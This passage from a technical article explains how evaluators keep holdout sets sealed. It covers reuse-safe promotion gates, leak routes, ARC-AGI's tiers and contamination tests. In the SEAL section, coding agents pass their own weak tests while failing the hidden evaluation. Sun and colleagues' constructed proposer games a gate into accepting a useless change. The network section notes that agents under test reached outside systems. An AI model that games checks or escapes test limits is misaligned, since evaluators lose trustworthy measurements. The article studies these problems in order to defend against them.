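| $(p+1)(p+2)$ | Other possible numbers of promotions | 2 | 12 |
| $\binom{t-1}{p}$ | The rounds in which the earlier promotions could have happened | 1 | 36 |
| $K^p$ | The candidates that could have won them | 1 | 16 |
| $K$ | The candidates in the current round | 4 | 4 |
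| Product | | 16 | 3,041,280 |

With $\alpha=0.05$, each comparison in round 1 gets a budget of 0.05/16, or about 0.003. In round 10 it gets about 0.000000016. REUSE spends half of this on the sign test and the other half on a lower bound for the size of the gain. If two systems differ on a share $d$ of the cases, the smallest gain that the gate can reliably detect is about

$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}.$$

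For 2,000 cases and $d=0.2$, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times 6.46}{2000}}\approx 3.6\text{ points in round 1},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.4\times 18.6}{2000}}\approx 6.1\text{ points in round 10}.$$

The formula is an approximation for large sets, and at this size the exact test would accept a true gain equal to the limit roughly 70% of the time. The budget shrinks by a factor of nearly 200,000 between the two rounds, but the detectable gain less than doubles because it depends on the logarithm of the budget. Keeping the limit at 3.6 points in round 10 would take about 5,800 cases.

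The rule is almost impossible to satisfy on small holdouts. With 200 cases, the two systems in this example would differ on about 40, and a candidate in round 10 would have to win at least 38 of those to pass.

Developers can lower the limit by using the development set to choose one candidate per round and submitting only that one. $K$ is then 1, and the limit in round 10 falls from 6.1 to 5.4 points. They can also skip the holdout in some rounds, since a round counts only if it uses the holdout. If the two promotions came in the first three uses, the limit at the fourth would be about 4.5 points.

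Sun and colleagues also show that a rule of this kind can't be much more lenient. They construct a proposer that learns only promotion decisions but can still get a useless change accepted. It attaches a random quirk to a small real improvement, adjusted so that the gate accepts the change only if the quirk happens to suit the holdout cases. After many promotions, it has collected many quirks that suit the holdout. It then adds them all again in one final candidate, with no real improvement. Their small advantages add up, as in the majority vote over random answer sheets, and the candidate passes unless the gate's threshold has risen fast enough with the number of promotions. The construction uses graded scores, so it doesn't rule out a more lenient pass-or-fail gate.

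#### The trial and its limits

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a table of forest data, using the task of predicting whether a patch of land had one type of tree cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed changes to a standard machine-learning program. Each run lasted 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round, and they repeated it with 30 random seeds for each rule and holdout size. They counted a promotion as false if the change did not raise accuracy on 50,000 further cases that no rule could use.

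The simplest alternative, best-of-$K$, promotes the candidate with the largest gain on the holdout. The Bonferroni rule divides the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons but does not account for adaptive reuse. The third rule, modelled on a method called PACE, tests every candidate at the 5% level.

| Rule | Final gain, 2,000 cases | False promotions | Final gain, 10,000 cases | False promotions |
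|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$K$ | 7.04 points | 75 of 390 | 7.19 points | 71 of 426 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 points | 4 of 193 | 7.23 points | 3 of 243 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 points | 0 of 38 | 6.90 points | 0 of 194 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 0 of 97 | 7.19 points | 0 of 177 |

REUSE made no false promotions and ended as high as best-of-$K$, but it also searched differently. The other rules tested their candidates on the holdout in every round, while REUSE built up a draft on 20,000 development cases and submitted it only when it was clearly better on those cases. In ten later runs with the same settings and 2,000 cases, it used the holdout about four times per run. A few REUSE runs gained 9 to 11 points, while no run under any other rule gained more than 7.44, so the search itself probably helped.

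A variant of REUSE that used the holdout in every round also made no false promotions, but it averaged only 1.0 promotion per run with 2,000 cases and 3.3 with 10,000. The researchers don't report this variant's final gain. With 2,000 cases, the Bonferroni rule made only slightly more promotions than it and gained 2.35 points, so the variant may well have been much weaker than the version in the table. Much of REUSE's success in this trial therefore seems to come from a large development set, which few teams with expensive agent tests will have.

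The trial is also weak evidence that a gate needs the correction for adaptive reuse. The Bonferroni rule, which lacks that correction, also made no false promotions. The 75 false promotions under best-of-$K$ did little damage. The worst lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, and the final systems were as good as REUSE's. False promotions would matter more where a single bad change can do serious harm, or where the company has to show that each change was an improvement.

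For that second purpose, REUSE keeps a guaranteed minimum for the total gain. With 2,000 cases, the sum of the lower bounds for each promotion guaranteed only 0.9 of the 7.0 points on average. A direct comparison of the final system with the first, with a separate 5% error allowance, guaranteed 3.1 points because it subtracts one margin instead of one per promotion.

The guarantee also depends on two assumptions. First, the holdout must be a random sample of independent cases that played no part in making the first system. This assumption fails before the first round if a language model saw the cases in training, or if many of the cases are related. Second, the promotion decisions must be the only information about the holdout that reaches the proposer. If an engineer looks at which cases failed and mentions them to a colleague, there are far more possible histories than the formula includes.

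### SEAL's hidden audit

SEAL is the no-regression gate from *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, for agents that rewrite both a program and its tests. It gives about as little feedback as REUSE but makes no statistical promise. If the candidate averages $c$ on the hidden audit cases and the incumbent averages $b$, SEAL accepts the candidate when

$$c\ \ge\ b-\max(\delta_{\min},\ \rho\,|b|),$$

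where $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set how large a drop it tolerates. After a rejection, SEAL restores the previous program together with its tests, so the agent can't keep an easier set of tests from a failed attempt.

In one experiment, language models spent ten rounds writing programs to play Atari games. Without an audit, the models' own tests gave them a final score of at least 0.70 out of 1 in all 35 pairings of a model with a game. In 15 of those pairings, the final program scored below the reference for random play on the hidden evaluation. That evaluation sometimes repeated the program's previous action at random, and the models' tests often didn't cover such conditions.

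On Breakout, the game studied most closely, all six models tested had higher final scores with SEAL than without protection. Gemini-3-Flash's average rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference. In 12 comparisons on three other games, scores rose in nine, stayed level in two and fell slightly in one. Each setting had at most a few runs, and their scores varied widely. One model averaged 35.1 on Breakout with SEAL, but its three runs spanned about 52 points.

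The researchers also tried revealing the audit's scores to the agents. Final results were worse for five of the six models and the same for the other. With three runs each, this is only suggestive, but it agrees with the theory that an optimiser can fit to exact scores.

In a small comparison that gave each method the same number of proposals, most of the improvement on Breakout came from keeping good versions, and the hidden audit added only a little. The average final score across four models was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests and restored the old version after a rejection, and 15.4 with SEAL. The audit mattered more in the main Breakout experiment, where the gate based on the agent's own tests did worse than SEAL with all five models that finished. However, that experiment didn't equalise the number of proposals.

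SEAL can still accept changes that do harm. In one run, a new version raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while its score in the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, because none came close enough to the inflated audit score. Performance can also decline slowly, because SEAL compares each candidate with the current version and the small losses it allows can add up. If it allowed a drop of 5% each time, ten successive drops could lower the original score by 40%. Also comparing each candidate with the best earlier version would prevent this but would require some extra runs.

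### Sequential tests and corrected scores

PACE (Shawn, 2026) uses acceptance tests that stay valid no matter when evaluators stop testing. With an ordinary test, evaluators have to fix the number of cases beforehand. If they check the p-value after every case and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05, they will accept a useless candidate much more than 5% of the time.

One standard way to avoid this problem is to treat the test as a series of bets. The evaluators start with one unit of play money and bet half of their current total on the candidate at each case where the two versions differ. The total grows by half if the candidate wins the case and shrinks by half if it loses. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluators can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the total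 reaches 20.

A candidate that wins its first eight such cases passes at once, because $1.5^8\approx 25.6$ is above 20, and the evaluators don't have to run the rest. However, the test is somewhat weaker. After the 14 wins and 4 losses from the earlier example, the stake is $1.5^{14}\times0.5^4\approx 18.2$, just short of 20, although the ordinary p-value was 0.015. The stake could have passed 20 earlier, depending on the order of the cases.

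Flexible stopping solves a different problem from reuse. Sun and colleagues point out that PACE controls the error of each decision separately, and that its guarantee holds only if the candidates don't depend on the cases used to test them. If every candidate is useless, a loop that runs 100 such tests at the 5% level will still accept about five on average. The version in the forest trial made few false promotions, but it used ordinary tests at a fixed sample size, so the trial didn't measure how much stopping early saves.

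*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu et al., 2026) proposes SIREN to correct the scores developers report for the winner's curse on benchmarks they have used adaptively. This correction matters when customers or regulators read the score, but it can't change a choice that developers have already made. In the example of 20 equally good variants, an ideal correction would reduce the winner's reported score from 79% to the true 70%. The team would still deploy the same variant, but wouldn't expect the extra nine points. The correction can help a gate only if it is applied before the candidate's score is compared with the pass mark.

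### One final test, or a fresh set each time

Evaluators can avoid most of these rules by using the holdout once, at the end. The ordinary sign test is then valid, and developers can receive the full results afterwards. The drawback is that developers get no feedback from the holdout while they work. If the candidate fails, they can revise it, but they need new cases to test the revision.

The other simple method is to draw a fresh holdout set for every decision. This removes adaptive reuse, and evaluators can move each used set into the development set, where engineers can learn from the failed cases. But evaluators still have to divide the error allowance among the decisions.

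The table below compares the total number of cases under each plan. It assumes one candidate per decision, versions that differ on 20% of cases, and an equal share of the error budget for every test that could arise. The evaluators want at most a 5% chance of any false acceptance over the whole project, and an 80% chance of accepting a true gain of 3 points when one comes up.

| Plan | 5 decisions | 20 decisions |
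|---|---|---|
| Development set only, then one final test | 1,370 | 1,370 |
| One reused set, yes-or-no answers, stop after three acceptances | 3,070 | 5,130 |
| One reused set, yes-or-no answers, no limit on acceptances | 3,190 | 8,480 |
| A fresh set for each decision | 11,200 | 59,200 |

For 20 decisions, using a fresh set each time takes about seven times as many cases as reusing one set with yes-or-no answers. Allowing at most three acceptances saves another 40%, so it is worth limiting acceptances as well as tests. If the loop doesn't need outside confirmation along the way, a single final test needs far fewer cases than either approach.

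The figures for reused sets hold only if developers learn just the yes-or-no result of each decision. Revealing one exact score or one list of failed cases can invalidate the calculation for every later decision. Leaks do much less harm with fresh sets, because a leak after the decision affects only cases that the gate will never use again.

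## How a holdout is kept sealed

The cases in a holdout, or information about them, can leak in six main ways:

- Someone publishes them.
- A web crawler collects them from a page that nobody meant to make public.
- A model's provider stores the prompts that contain them.
- Staff read the failed cases and act on what they saw.
- The gate reports scores in too much detail.
- An engineer copies a case into the examples used to tune the system.

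### Publication and web crawling

Deleting a published case doesn't remove the copies others have made, so evaluators have to assume that later models trained on it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, and two of the models it used came out after the games. The study hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from the agents. But a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or responds, so the study treats the agents' near-perfect scores as results for the public set only.

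A canary string is a long random string that evaluators put in every file of a test set. AI developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string from its first half, it almost certainly saw the string in training, because the string is too random to guess. Canaries don't keep test files out of the training data if the developer doesn't filter for them. The string is also lost when someone copies a question into a forum post without the rest of the file, so a model that doesn't know the string may still know the answers.

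Encryption gives stronger protection. A crawler can't read an encrypted archive even if the password is on the same page, although a person can open it and post the contents. For a sealed set, evaluators store the key separately from the files, which protects the cases if someone steals a disk or misplaces a backup. But the model has to read the cases unencrypted, so this protection ends when the test begins.

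### Testing someone else's model

ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain any data from its tests. It also leaves web search off, because searches could leak hidden tasks to the web. It can remove a provider's results and ban that provider from future tests. But an evaluator can't see from outside whether a provider has deleted the prompts.

A provider may also refuse such terms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists the model's scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, but not on the third. A gate that depends on such an agreement may have no score when the company wants to release the model.

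Evaluators can keep hidden tasks from leaking by running the model on their own machines. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which teams submitted programs that ran without internet access. Some of the best programs trained on the worked examples in each hidden task during the test, but they could not send the tasks out.

The drawback is that a company has to hand over its model, and the model has to fit the evaluators' hardware. Each entry in the 2024 competition got about $10 worth of computing, while a separate ranking for commercial models allowed up to $10,000. The second version of ARC-AGI allows more computing, but *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, can write only about 62,000 tokens per test input in the 12 hours allowed. That is enough for one long attempt, although the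 rules permit two.

Confidential computing is meant to allow tests in which both the model and the cases stay secret. It uses processors that encrypt part of their memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. A test could work as follows:

1. The evaluator and the company review the test program together.
2. The program starts in the protected memory, and the processor signs a fingerprint of its code.
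3. Both sides check the signed fingerprint, then send the program the keys to the encrypted cases and the encrypted model.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the total score.

Both sides have to trust the processor's maker, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected memory. A bug in the test program could also reveal cases through the program's output.

Agents also need network limits, because any connection can carry cases out or bring answers in. Evaluators can block the internet and provide local copies of the software that an agent normally downloads, or allow only a short list of addresses. Cases can still leak through an approved address if anyone can upload files to the site. An agent without internet access may perform worse than it would in real use, which is a particular problem for a dangerous-capability gate. Agents under test have reached outside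 systems connected with a benchmark, so evaluators should test the network limits before relying on them.

### People, reports and copied cases

A holdout can influence a system even if none of its cases enter the training data. In Meiklejohn's song-recognition project, a developer might learn from the holdout that the model often confuses two songs, "So Ready" and "Arrow". If the developer then adds a feature that measures rhythm and runs the test again, the holdout has influenced the model's design. The same is true if the developer drops short tracks because they lower the score, or stops work once the score looks good. It also applies when an AI agent reads the evaluation report and proposes the next change.

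A scoring service usually protects the holdout. Developers submit a system, and the service runs it and returns only a total score or a pass/fail result. The service keeps the answers away from the system and uses them only for scoring. Each total still reveals a little about the holdout, so the service also has to limit the number of test runs.

A total score doesn't show developers why a system failed, but evaluators can use public cases to show them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set and links to replays of the two models on the public games. Readers can therefore watch how the models fail without seeing a hidden game.

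Engineers can copy a failed holdout case into an agent's instructions or training examples, often just to fix the bug it exposed. Before each gate decision, someone with access to both the holdout and the development files can search those files for holdout text. This search easily finds exact copies but can miss reworded cases.

An access log helps evaluators decide whether a holdout is still sealed. It records who opened which files and which system version they tested. Meiklejohn's project keeps a permanent record of every candidate and scoring policy that has used a holdout. A log can't record what people remember or tell each other, though. Anyone who can edit it can also hide that they opened a file, so the people with access to the cases shouldn't control the log.

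### Proving that the set has not changed

Outsiders can't inspect a sealed set, so its owner could replace hard cases with easy ones after seeing a poor result. A published hash makes such a change detectable. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 64-character string called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

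Before the first test, the owner puts all the cases and scoring rules in a file $D$, picks a long random number $r$ and publishes

$$h=H(r\,\|\,D),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that one follows the other. Later the owner gives $r$ and $D$ to an auditor, or publishes them when the set retires. Anyone who has both can recompute $h$ and check that it matches.

The random number $r$ prevents outsiders from guessing the holdout. Suppose the coding company published its pool of 600 cases and the code that drew the holdout, but kept the random seed secret. If the hash didn't include $r$, an outsider could try seeds until one produced a split that matched the published hash. An owner can also hash each case separately, with its own random number, and then reveal one disputed case to an auditor while keeping the others sealed.

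The hash doesn't prove that nobody read the cases, that the owner used them to calculate the published score, or that they measure the right thing. Meiklejohn's project at one point used a 90-second rule to find improvised passages in recordings. That rule would have labelled several minutes of composed music as improvised on any holdout, however well sealed.

### ARC-AGI's three tiers

ARC-AGI combines many of these protections, and its three versions show how its organisers changed them as problems appeared.

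| Version | Public | Semi-private | Fully private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 training and 400 evaluation tasks | 100 tasks, added in 2024 | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 1,000 training and 120 evaluation tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

(*ARC Prize 2025* counts only the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-2 that came from the first version.)

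In 2024, ARC Prize added a tier of semi-private tasks to send to the companies whose models it tests. It sends them only these tasks and runs the fully private ones offline.

By then, four competitions had used the same 100 private tasks and reported an estimated 10,000 scores. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) think that a single score reveals little, but that over thousands of attempts participants could learn what the hidden tasks were like by seeing which changes raised their scores. The total may be higher than 10,000, since *ARC Prize 2024* reports 17,789 entries in that year's competition alone, though some may not have produced a score.

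The organisers changed the scoring for the second version, and the live ranking during the 2025 competition showed scores on the semi-private tasks. According to the competition page for *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers reported private scores only once, after entries had closed, and teams had to publish their code before receiving them. Teams therefore got repeated feedback only from the semi-private set.

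The sets in the first version also differed in difficulty. The public evaluation tasks were generally easier than the private ones, and only two people had originally tested the private tasks. For the second version, Chollet and colleagues had 407 people make 13,405 attempts at candidate tasks. They paid each person $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task solved. Human testers can leak tasks too. To prevent this, the team rented computers and ran the tests in person, according to AI Engineer's notes on a talk by Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president.

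Chollet and colleagues kept a task only if at least two people solved at least part of it within their first two attempts. They also looked for pairs of tasks that a single program could probably solve, and removed the overlap. They then calculated the share of people who solved each task and divided the tasks so that average human accuracy in the three evaluation sets differed by no more than 1 percentage point.

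Matching averages is useful, but two sets can have the same average even if one contains mostly medium tasks and the other a mix of very easy and very hard ones. Between two and ten people attempted each task, so the difficulty of any single task is uncertain. The organisers also preferred new tasks for the hidden sets and left published ones in the public set. The sets may still be similarly difficult for AI systems. The solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), whose final settings came from the public evaluation tasks, scored 76.1% on those tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones.

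### ARC-AGI-3 and training on similar tasks

Companies can prepare for a hidden set without seeing any of it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of ARC-like tasks, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful reasoning. The organisers believe something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, whether or not the companies intended it. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning matched numbers to the colours used in ARC tasks, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but not that any hidden task had leaked, because the public tasks use the same colours.

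In response, the organisers made the hidden games of the third version deliberately different from the public ones, with little overlap in their rules, and cut the public set to a small demonstration. One of their early experiments showed that software built around known games may not help with others. Researchers wrote supporting software for agents with three public games in mind, and the organisers then tested it on the rest of the public set. With one team's software, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

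As with splits by family, a gap between public and hidden scores may then reflect only a difference in difficulty. For ARC-AGI-3, even the direction of that difference is unclear. The paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best semi-private score was 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long tasks. Sealing the games can't show how much of such a rise comes from practice on similar games.

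The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from another private test, Guanghan Ning's set of interactive puzzles called Witness. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, improved on its predecessor far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor on a puzzle that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar games, while Kamradt replied that it doesn't rule out broader gains in reasoning. Results on a few puzzles can't settle the question, but they suggest that a session notice from ICLR, a machine learning conference, goes too far when it calls contamination "impossible by design" for benchmarks that stay private. Developers can train on close imitations even if no case leaks.

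### Opened holdouts and their replacements

Once developers have used anything from the holdout beyond the allowed feedback to change a system, the holdout becomes development data for that system. They can't make it a holdout again by deleting the results, starting a new branch of the code or asking another agent to rerun the test. Meiklejohn applies this rule only to the claim that the results influenced. If developers used a concert recording to tune a song recogniser, they can't use it to confirm that the recogniser or its later versions work, but they can still use it in an unrelated study of how to remove crowd noise. In doubtful cases, he treats the data as opened.

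Keeping cases sealed is hard for small teams, because they can't learn from those cases. Meiklejohn proposes using opened cases freely for debugging, keeping a small sealed set to test one finished candidate, and collecting new cases as they arise.

Evaluators should also retire a set when it has used up its feedback allowance, when they suspect a leak, or when systems solve nearly all of it. If the retired cases are safe to publish, outsiders can check them against the original hash.

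Evaluators who rotate holdouts write several at once. The coding company could write 720 cases, seal them as four sets of 180 with the same strata, and use one each quarter. It would then have a replacement ready if a set leaked. But the later sets could become outdated before the company used them, and one break-in could expose them all if the company stored them together. ARC Prize instead releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year.

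### Keeping scores comparable

Two sets written to the same specification still differ by chance. If an agent solves 60% of cases on average, the difference between its scores on two random sets of 180 cases will have a standard deviation of about 5 points. A promotion gate can avoid this problem by running both the incumbent and the candidate on the new set.

A gate with a fixed pass mark has to link the old and new sets, usually by running the same systems on both. Suppose five systems average 58% on the old set and 54% on the new one. The new set is about 4 points harder for them, so a pass mark of 65% should become 61%. The five systems shouldn't include versions that developers selected or tuned with the old set. Their scores on that set would be inflated, so the new set would look harder than it is and the pass mark would fall too far. Agents from other companies, or a version from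 before the old set's first use, would be better choices.

Evaluators can also keep some old cases in the new set and compare systems on those. This avoids rerunning old systems, but the shared cases have had more exposure than the rest.

Adjusting the pass mark makes sense only if the new set is harder by a similar amount for all the systems that the gate will test. That is not true of the ARC-AGI versions. On ARC Prize's results page, Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.6 both score 87.5% on the first version, but 42.4% and 67.1% on the second. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon score 92.5% and 91.3% on the second version, but 7.8% and 97.5% on the third, though the software around the models may explain part of that last difference. No fixed adjustment could convert one version's scores into another's, which is unsurprising because ARC Prize designs each version to test something new. A gate that has to apply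 the same standard every year needs a replacement set with the same mix of cases as the old one. Evaluators who want to test new abilities can add a separate set.

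## What a gap between public and holdout scores shows

An evaluator with both a public and a holdout set can run a model on each and compare the scores. If the sets are equally difficult and developers could see only the public one, a higher public score suggests contamination or tuning. This check doesn't require access to the model's training data, which companies rarely reveal.

### Other causes of a gap

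A public score can also be higher for reasons unrelated to exposure:

- The public cases may be easier, as the original ImageNet images were.
- The sets may be small. The coding company has 60 public cases and 180 in its holdout. If an agent's true pass rate is 70% on both, the gap between its two scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so even a gap of 13 points could be chance.
- The scoring may differ, for example because the evaluators changed the grading model or the time limit between the two runs.

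Evaluators can allow for unequal difficulty by also testing a reference model that cannot have seen the public cases, usually because its developer finished training it before they came out. If $P$ is the public score and $H$ the holdout score, the gap left to explain for model $m$, given reference model $r$, is

$$(P_m-H_m)-(P_r-H_r).$$

Suppose a new agent scores 78% on the public set and 68% on the holdout, while an older model scores 66% and 60%. Judging by the older model, the public set seems about 6 points easier, which leaves the new agent with an excess gap of 4 points. Ideally the two models are about equally capable, because harder cases don't lower every model's score by the same amount. Evaluators also have to run both models with the same software and grader.

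The excess gap is still noisy after the subtraction. With 500 cases in each set, and two models that get different results on a quarter of them, its standard error is about 3 points. A gap of zero also doesn't prove that a model is clean. The holdout may have leaked as well, or the developer may have trained on imitations of the test, which raises both scores.

### MCP-Atlas and the Power Systems Agent Benchmark

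*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks, split at random into 500 public and 500 private ones. The tasks require an agent to find information with tools such as web search, maps and databases, accessed through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. A language model compares the agent's answer with a list of facts, and the agent passes if its answer covers at least 75% of them.

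Nearly all the models scored higher on the public tasks than on the holdout tasks, with gaps ranging from -0.8 to +9.6 points. The gaps clustered by developer, averaging 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. One possible explanation is that some companies trained on the public release, which includes the expected facts and a worked solution for every task.

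Bandi and colleagues instead call the pattern an "audit signal", meaning a reason to investigate. They note that the groups are small and uneven, and that the gap can reflect the split or how each company's models connect to the tools. The open-source average shows how little data there is. If it covers all three open-source models, including the one at -0.8, the other two had an average gap of about 6 points, larger than the average for Google's or Anthropic's models.

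The results for o3 Pro also make contamination an unlikely explanation for most of the gap among OpenAI models. OpenAI released o3 Pro in June 2025, months before the public tasks came out, yet its gap, like every OpenAI model's, was at least 7 points. Something other than training on the published tasks must have produced that gap, and it probably affected the newer models too. No other OpenAI model's gap exceeded o3 Pro's by more than 2.6 points, which is within the noise. The comparison is imperfect, since o3 Pro solved only 44.5% of all tasks and the best OpenAI models solved more than 70%.

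Chance in how the tasks were split may explain part of the gap. If a model passes 65% of 1,000 tasks and they are divided at random, the gap between its public and holdout scores has a standard error of about 3 points. Models tend to fail the same tasks, so a split that puts more of the hard ones in one set shifts almost every model's gap in the same direction, and testing 20 models does little to average out the error.

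*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) found no such gap when testing engineering agents. The benchmark has 41 types of task, such as calculating a fault current or scheduling generators, with one public case of each. It generates its holdout from a secret random seed instead of storing one. The generator takes a public case and redraws its numbers, then keeps the result only if a reference program can solve it and no small change to that solution scores higher. Anyone can inspect the generator without learning which cases it will produce.

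| Agent | Perfect solutions, public | Perfect solutions, holdout | Average score, public | Average score, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 38 of 41 | 40 of 41 | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Cursor | 39 of 41 | 41 of 41 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode | 39 of 41 | 39 of 41 | 0.951 | 0.973 |

These results could hardly have shown contamination even if there had been any. Each agent solved at least 39 of the 41 fresh cases perfectly, so an agent that remembered every public answer would have gained two cases at most. Each agent also ran only once, and the public cases were so new that the models had little chance to train on them.

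Trashchenkov's case for the generator is therefore that it will be useful later, once models have trained on the public cases. The evaluator can then draw a new holdout that matches the public set far more closely than two random halves of a pool would match each other. A gap between the two scores would suggest that a model remembered particular numbers or answers. It would not reveal practice on the 41 types of task, because that helps equally with the redrawn cases. The generator also can vary some types less than others. In a trial with eight draws of each type, it produced eight different cases for every type except locating a faulty section of line, for which it produced only four.

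### Experiments with deliberate contamination

Comparisons between existing models can't show how much a given amount of exposure raises a score. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled the exposure by training small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions.

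Up to ten copies in the training text made almost no difference to the share of problems the models solved. The share rose sharply at about 100 copies and reached its maximum at the highest numbers of copies. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

The researchers then tested two altered versions of the problems, one with new wording and the same numbers, and the other with the same wording but new numbers and answers. The largest model solved no more than 0.04% of the problems in either version, however many copies it had trained on, which was no better than the model trained on no copies. The contaminated models had learned to recite solutions without learning any mathematics that carried over to a reworded problem.

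A model's loss was much more sensitive to test-set exposure than its score. The loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to the reference solutions, token by token. With just one copy of the test set in the training data, almost all the models had a lower loss than the researchers estimate a clean model would reach with unlimited training. An evaluator who can see a model's probabilities might therefore detect exposure too light to produce a gap in scores.

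Later training and the temperature setting also affect the gap. Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the copies. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test-set loss for models that had seen few copies, but raised it for models that had seen more than ten, probably because they forgot some of the memorised solutions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the score of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of about 40, to the level of clean models. The added randomness can divert a model from a solution that it has only memorised, so a contaminated model can show a large gap at one temperature and none at another.

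The main limitation is that the clean models solved practically none of the problems, so every correct answer from a contaminated model was a recitation. A commercial model can solve many such problems without help, and a partly remembered solution may be enough for it to solve some of the rest. For such models, ten copies could matter more than they did here, and rewording a problem might not remove all of the benefit.

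### Rewritten cases and memorisation filters

Evaluators without a matched holdout can make one by rewriting some of the public cases. Anthropic did this for its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, after finding that its training data contained most of the questions and answers from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts from scientific papers. It rewrote 100 items so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, if the original asked for the second-highest line on a chart, the new version might ask for the second-lowest.

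Claude Mythos Preview and models from Google and OpenAI all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. Anthropic concludes that memorisation contributed little to its model's result. That conclusion is fair for large effects. But since all three models improved, the rewriting probably made the questions slightly easier, which could hide a small benefit from memorisation. Testing a model that had never seen CharXiv would have shown how much easier they were.

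Rewriting doesn't work for every test. Anthropic also found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on exam and textbook material, in its training data. Too few of the test's questions were suitable for rewriting, so the company left it out of the card. A gate should have a rule, fixed in advance, for what happens when a score is too doubtful to use.

BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, which allows a simpler check for memorisation. Without web access, a model should fail most of the questions unless it already knows the answers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with its tools and 24.0% without tools or extended reasoning. It reached some of the correct answers in the second test through long chains of deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% score from counting only short responses a better upper bound on memorisation.

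Anthropic filtered out suspicious tasks from three versions of SWE-bench. A model compared each attempted fix with the reference fix and estimated the probability that the attempt came from memory. The evidence included code identical to the reference where other solutions were possible, and comments with the same distinctive wording. If any compared model had an attempt that exceeded a threshold, Anthropic removed the task for all the models. It repeated the analysis across the full range of thresholds. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8 to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark. Claude Mythos Preview had led Claude Opus 4.6 by between 9.5 and 24.4 points, and that lead shrank by at most 3.5 points.

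A lead can survive this filter even if it comes from memorisation, because the detector misses some memorised fixes. The GitHub user kmdupr33, in *anthropic-error*, simulates 500 tasks, of which an older model solves 80%. A newer model solves those and half of the rest, and the simulation gives each extra solution a raised probability of memorisation. Filtering at a threshold of 0.7 would then cut the newer model's lead from 10 points to about 4.5. The real leads shrank less than that, especially the largest one, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of them. Anthropic also reports similar gains on internal tests that it kept out of training. But comparing code can't detect memorisation when a model reproduces what a fix does with different code.

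*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 difficult public questions written by experts, and a private set for checking later models for overfitting. The organisers rejected any submitted question that leading models could answer, which makes the remaining questions unusually hard for those particular models. The private questions need to have passed the same filter for the two scores to be comparable.

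An agent with web access can also find the published answers during the test. When Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam with search tools, it blocked sites known to discuss the questions. It then had a model review the transcripts and marked an answer wrong if the agent had retrieved it from such a source.

### SWE-bench and the difference between leaked and defective cases

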